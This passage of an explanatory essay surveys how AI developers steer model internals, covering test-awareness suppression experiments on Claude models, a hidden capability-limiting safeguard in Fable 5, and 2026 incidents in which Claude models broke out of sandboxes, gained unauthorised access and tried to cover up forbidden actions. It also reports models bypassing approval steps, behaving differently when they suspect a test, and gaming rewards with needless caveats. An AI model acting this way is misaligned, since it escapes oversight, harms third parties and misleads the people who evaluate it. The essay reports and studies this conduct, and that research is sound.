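On the first set, every direction made the model mention a test less often, but most raised misbehaviour only to between 1 and 5 per cent or not at all. Ten random features applied at the same strength reduced mentions by less and caused no misbehaviour. This is fairly good evidence that the effects came from the content of the directions and not simply from disturbing the model.

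In the scenario with the compliance scan, the unedited model refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the internal direction associated with being tested, the model deleted them. Awareness of being tested may therefore affect a reply that doesn't mention it. But the edited model deleted the files without reasoning about it, which is unusual even when Claude misbehaves. Anthropic accepts that the edit may have impaired the model's reasoning.

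This experiment shows that awareness of being tested accounts for some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but it can't establish how often the model would misbehave without that awareness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the edit as revealing that Sonnet 4.5 was misaligned at a rate of roughly 8 per cent. That figure is the highest of 14 results, at a strength the researchers had tuned to make the effects as large as possible without badly degrading the text. Other directions that also stopped the model from mentioning tests gave zero.

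The DeepMind team also describes the model as choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic points out that the results can be explained without this strategy, since recognising a test might remind the model of its principles.

Suppressing test awareness had a stronger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, saved partway through training, and sometimes raised its misbehaviour above Sonnet 4's. This version also mentioned tests less often before any edit. The finished model had therefore improved in ways that did not depend on recognising tests. The researchers also checked whether four of the features predicted which of 1,000 replies from the unedited earlier version would be bad. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the features predicted this only slightly better than chance.

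Longer tests, in which another model played the user and the surroundings in 50 scenarios, gave similar results. The researchers had to steer more weakly in these tests to keep Sonnet 4.5 coherent. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model ran a simulated mine at full production after learning that its runoff was poisoning villagers. It mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue aims of its own. No edit made it behave worse than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

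### A less clear result on Mythos 5

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two versions of one model with the same weights. Fable 5 has more safeguards and is open to the public. The researchers suppressed three directions in 200 scenarios, this time at every layer. The push at each layer was only a hundredth of the typical length of an activation, but the pushes add up in the residual stream.

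Only one direction both reduced mentions of a test and clearly increased misbehaviour. The researchers had found it by contrasting two sets of prompts, one about an agent that behaves differently when watched and one about an agent that doesn't. The largest increases were in accepting permission the model couldn't verify and bypassing approval steps. In the most affected replies, the model often identified the problem while reasoning but went ahead anyway.

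The control results were less reassuring than before. The controls were five directions derived from pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Their effects on misbehaviour were similar to or smaller than that of the best test-awareness direction, so some of the increase might come from steering in general. The drop in mentions of a test is better evidence of a specific effect, because the controls didn't consistently raise or lower the number of mentions.

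A direction can also affect behaviour other than the one it is named for. In research published by Goodfire, Aranguri and Bloom found that the direction contrasting a test with a conversation may also make a model friendlier and more conversational. Anthropic saw the same effect in some of its own experiments and expects some mixing of this kind to be unavoidable.

Test awareness may not be a single thing, either. Anthropic measured it in Mythos 5 with directions in the model's activations, with natural language autoencoders, and by asking the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. The three measures agreed only weakly. If they capture different kinds of awareness, suppressing one kind may leave the others in place.

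Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests much more often than earlier models did, and that its internals can largely distinguish tests from real use. It also reports that this has so far changed the model's behaviour only modestly.

Anthropic applied these edits during tests. It would have no reason to sell a model with them, because they tend to make the model behave worse.

### A hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

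A different kind of edit may have reached customers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it wanted to avoid helping other developers build powerful models without adequate safeguards. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), the model would become less effective when someone asked for help with frontier language models. Users would get no notice when this happened. The card listed the possible methods as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", the last of which means training small add-ons to the weights.

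Anthropic expected the restriction to affect roughly 0.03 per cent of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). Critics objected that a tool should either do what users ask or tell them that it won't. In a statement to Wired, reproduced by Willison, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. By 11 June, two days after the original card's date, it had rewritten the card to describe a replacement. A classifier now detects such requests. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable Opus model then answers them, and users are told which model replied.

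Anthropic confirms in the revised card that the first version changed the model's capabilities while it ran. The method may have been steering, but changing the prompt would also fit that description. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which Anthropic treated as a possible sign of distress in the model. It reports that the launched version did not increase signs of distress.

This safeguard deliberately made the model less useful for certain requests, and Golden Gate Claude, the other public case, was a demonstration, so neither repaired a fault. The Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5 cards describe no internal edit that Anthropic kept in a released model as a repair, though models released since then could contain one.

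The Fable 5 card reports that, in tests, the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors did. Anthropic largely dealt with this through an ordinary repair, changing the system prompt in its Claude app, and plans to correct the problem in training for future models.

### Finding causes instead of editing

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The summary of its new priorities lists monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words, tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on how models think and generalise, but it doesn't list repairing models by editing them.

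Developers examine their models' internals partly because written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what models do. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were representing when they acted.

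Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. It stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and chose problems on which it could measure progress, with the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as its leading example. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team advises researchers to start with simple methods (prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning) and to design new ones only when these fail.

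The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It expected detectors built from their features to work better on unfamiliar text, but they mostly didn't. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) writes that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but that simple steering vectors and probes work better when the researcher already knows the concept. This agrees with the cost estimates and comparisons above. He notes that a single pair of prompts was enough to find a useful direction in Sonnet 4.5.

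Within this programme, developers use steering mostly to run experiments. Interpretability can also help them repair a model by showing what needs fixing. For example, natural language autoencoders helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find the mistranslated training data behind Claude's replies in Russian.

### How Anthropic responded to the incidents of 2026

A developer's response to a serious fault better shows which repairs it trusts. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported another in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor containment and partly to two faults in the models. The models seem to have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they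 were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Anthropic immediately changed the models' surroundings. It moved its riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes, which are computing environments sealed off from other systems. It also built a classifier for escape attempts, which blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic paused some reinforcement learning for several weeks and asked outside testers to follow new rules.

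For the models themselves, Anthropic focused on training. It has found that tasks which a model can cheat on, or can't complete without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such tasks from its own collection. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, misbehaved less. Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training explains everything that happened in the summer.

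Anthropic had already made one repair on this basis. In February 2026, during reinforcement learning, Claude Mythos Preview began to address notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. Some other training tasks did have a reviewer, so the habit had spread from them, much as the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. The model was also earning reward for honesty by adding caveat after caveat. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a saved version without these habits, and changed the tasks before continuing.

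Anthropic lost only three days of one stage of training because it caught the fault during the run, whereas OpenAI couldn't remove the cause of the goblins from GPT-5.5 in time. Preventing further faults took more effort. In April Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, and it withdrew more than 10 per cent of them until they were fixed.

Interpretability helped researchers investigate whether the models had known that the systems were real. They examined the models' internal states, and also reran the incidents with small changes to the surroundings. In a follow-up, Anthropic reports renewed work to remove tasks that encourage misbehaviour, along with more alignment training. Anthropic has perhaps published the most work on editing its own models, yet it responded to its most serious faults with better containment, better data and more training. It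 doesn't report testing an edit as an alternative, so its choice isn't evidence that an edit would have failed.

### Companies that sell internal control

Smaller companies make stronger claims for internal edits, and have a commercial interest in doing so. Guide Labs, for example, sells interpretable models. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model whose every output passes through a layer of labelled concepts. A developer can suppress a concept while the model runs, or replace the concepts a harmful prompt activates with those of a refusal such as "I cannot help with that".

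On a sample of harmful prompts, this cut the rate of harmful replies from 80 to 29 per cent without fine-tuning. Guide Labs reports that fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples had a smaller effect. But the fine-tuned model was a different one, LLaMA-8B, so the difference may be partly due to the model rather than the method. Fine-tuning Steerling-8B itself on 10,000 examples would have been a fairer test, and by the earlier estimates would have cost about $3 in chip time.

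The comparison also covered only harmful prompts. Copying the concepts of a refusal onto a prompt should make almost any model refuse. The difficulty is keeping it from refusing harmless requests, as the experiment with Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature showed. Steerling-8B had not gone through post-training, so it had little tendency to refuse before the edit. Guide Labs acknowledges that it has only begun to test the method's reliability, and that the results depend on the quality of the concepts.

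A developer can't add this layer of concepts to an existing model with a quick edit, because it is built into Steerling-8B's design. Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens, which would cost about $146,000 by the earlier formula. Adopting such a design for the 200-billion-weight example would require one full retraining, at about $67 million, to make later edits easier.

Goodfire's proposal to use internal signals as training rewards would still require training, which the signals would direct. Anthropic shares the critics' worry about evasion when it comes to its own monitoring, and it modified the new classifier for reinforcement learning so that models would have no incentive to evade it.

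Anthropic has also used two ideas from Goodfire's research to judge its tests, though not to train Claude. One is the method of exaggerating differences between two models, which came from a study by Aranguri and McGrath. The other is the warning about the test-awareness direction.

### Why edits are more common in tests than in products

Serving cost explains little of this, since a steering vector adds almost nothing to a model's computation. Anthropic was evidently willing to change how Fable 5 ran for a small share of requests, and it named steering as one method. A company that already runs classifiers on its traffic can probably also do the engineering that steering requires.

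Unreliability is a better explanation. The Sonnet 4.5 researchers chose steering strengths by trial and error, needed different strengths for short and long tests, and used a classifier to discard garbled replies. This is workable in an experiment, where a direction that does nothing wastes only some computing time and researchers can compare results with random directions to judge which effects to ignore. In a product, customers would receive the garbled replies too. Anthropic calls for more systematic ways to choose the strength and detect damage, and a product would need them more than an experiment does.

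The alternatives to internal edits are also hard to beat. Anthropic used a prompt for the conversations about self-harm, a rollback for the reviewer notes, and another model to handle requests to build rival models. OpenAI addressed flattery and goblins with prompts, a rollback and changes to training. Both companies were going to train new models anyway, so they could leave the lasting correction to the next round. Studies that compare internal edits with these methods on the same task seldom find a clear advantage for edits.

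Developers may keep some edits secret. A user who sees only a model's replies can't tell whether its developer has steered it, changed its prompt or fine-tuned it. People learned of the hidden limits on Fable 5 because Anthropic had described them in its system card. The criticism that followed may discourage developers from using such edits, or just from disclosing them.
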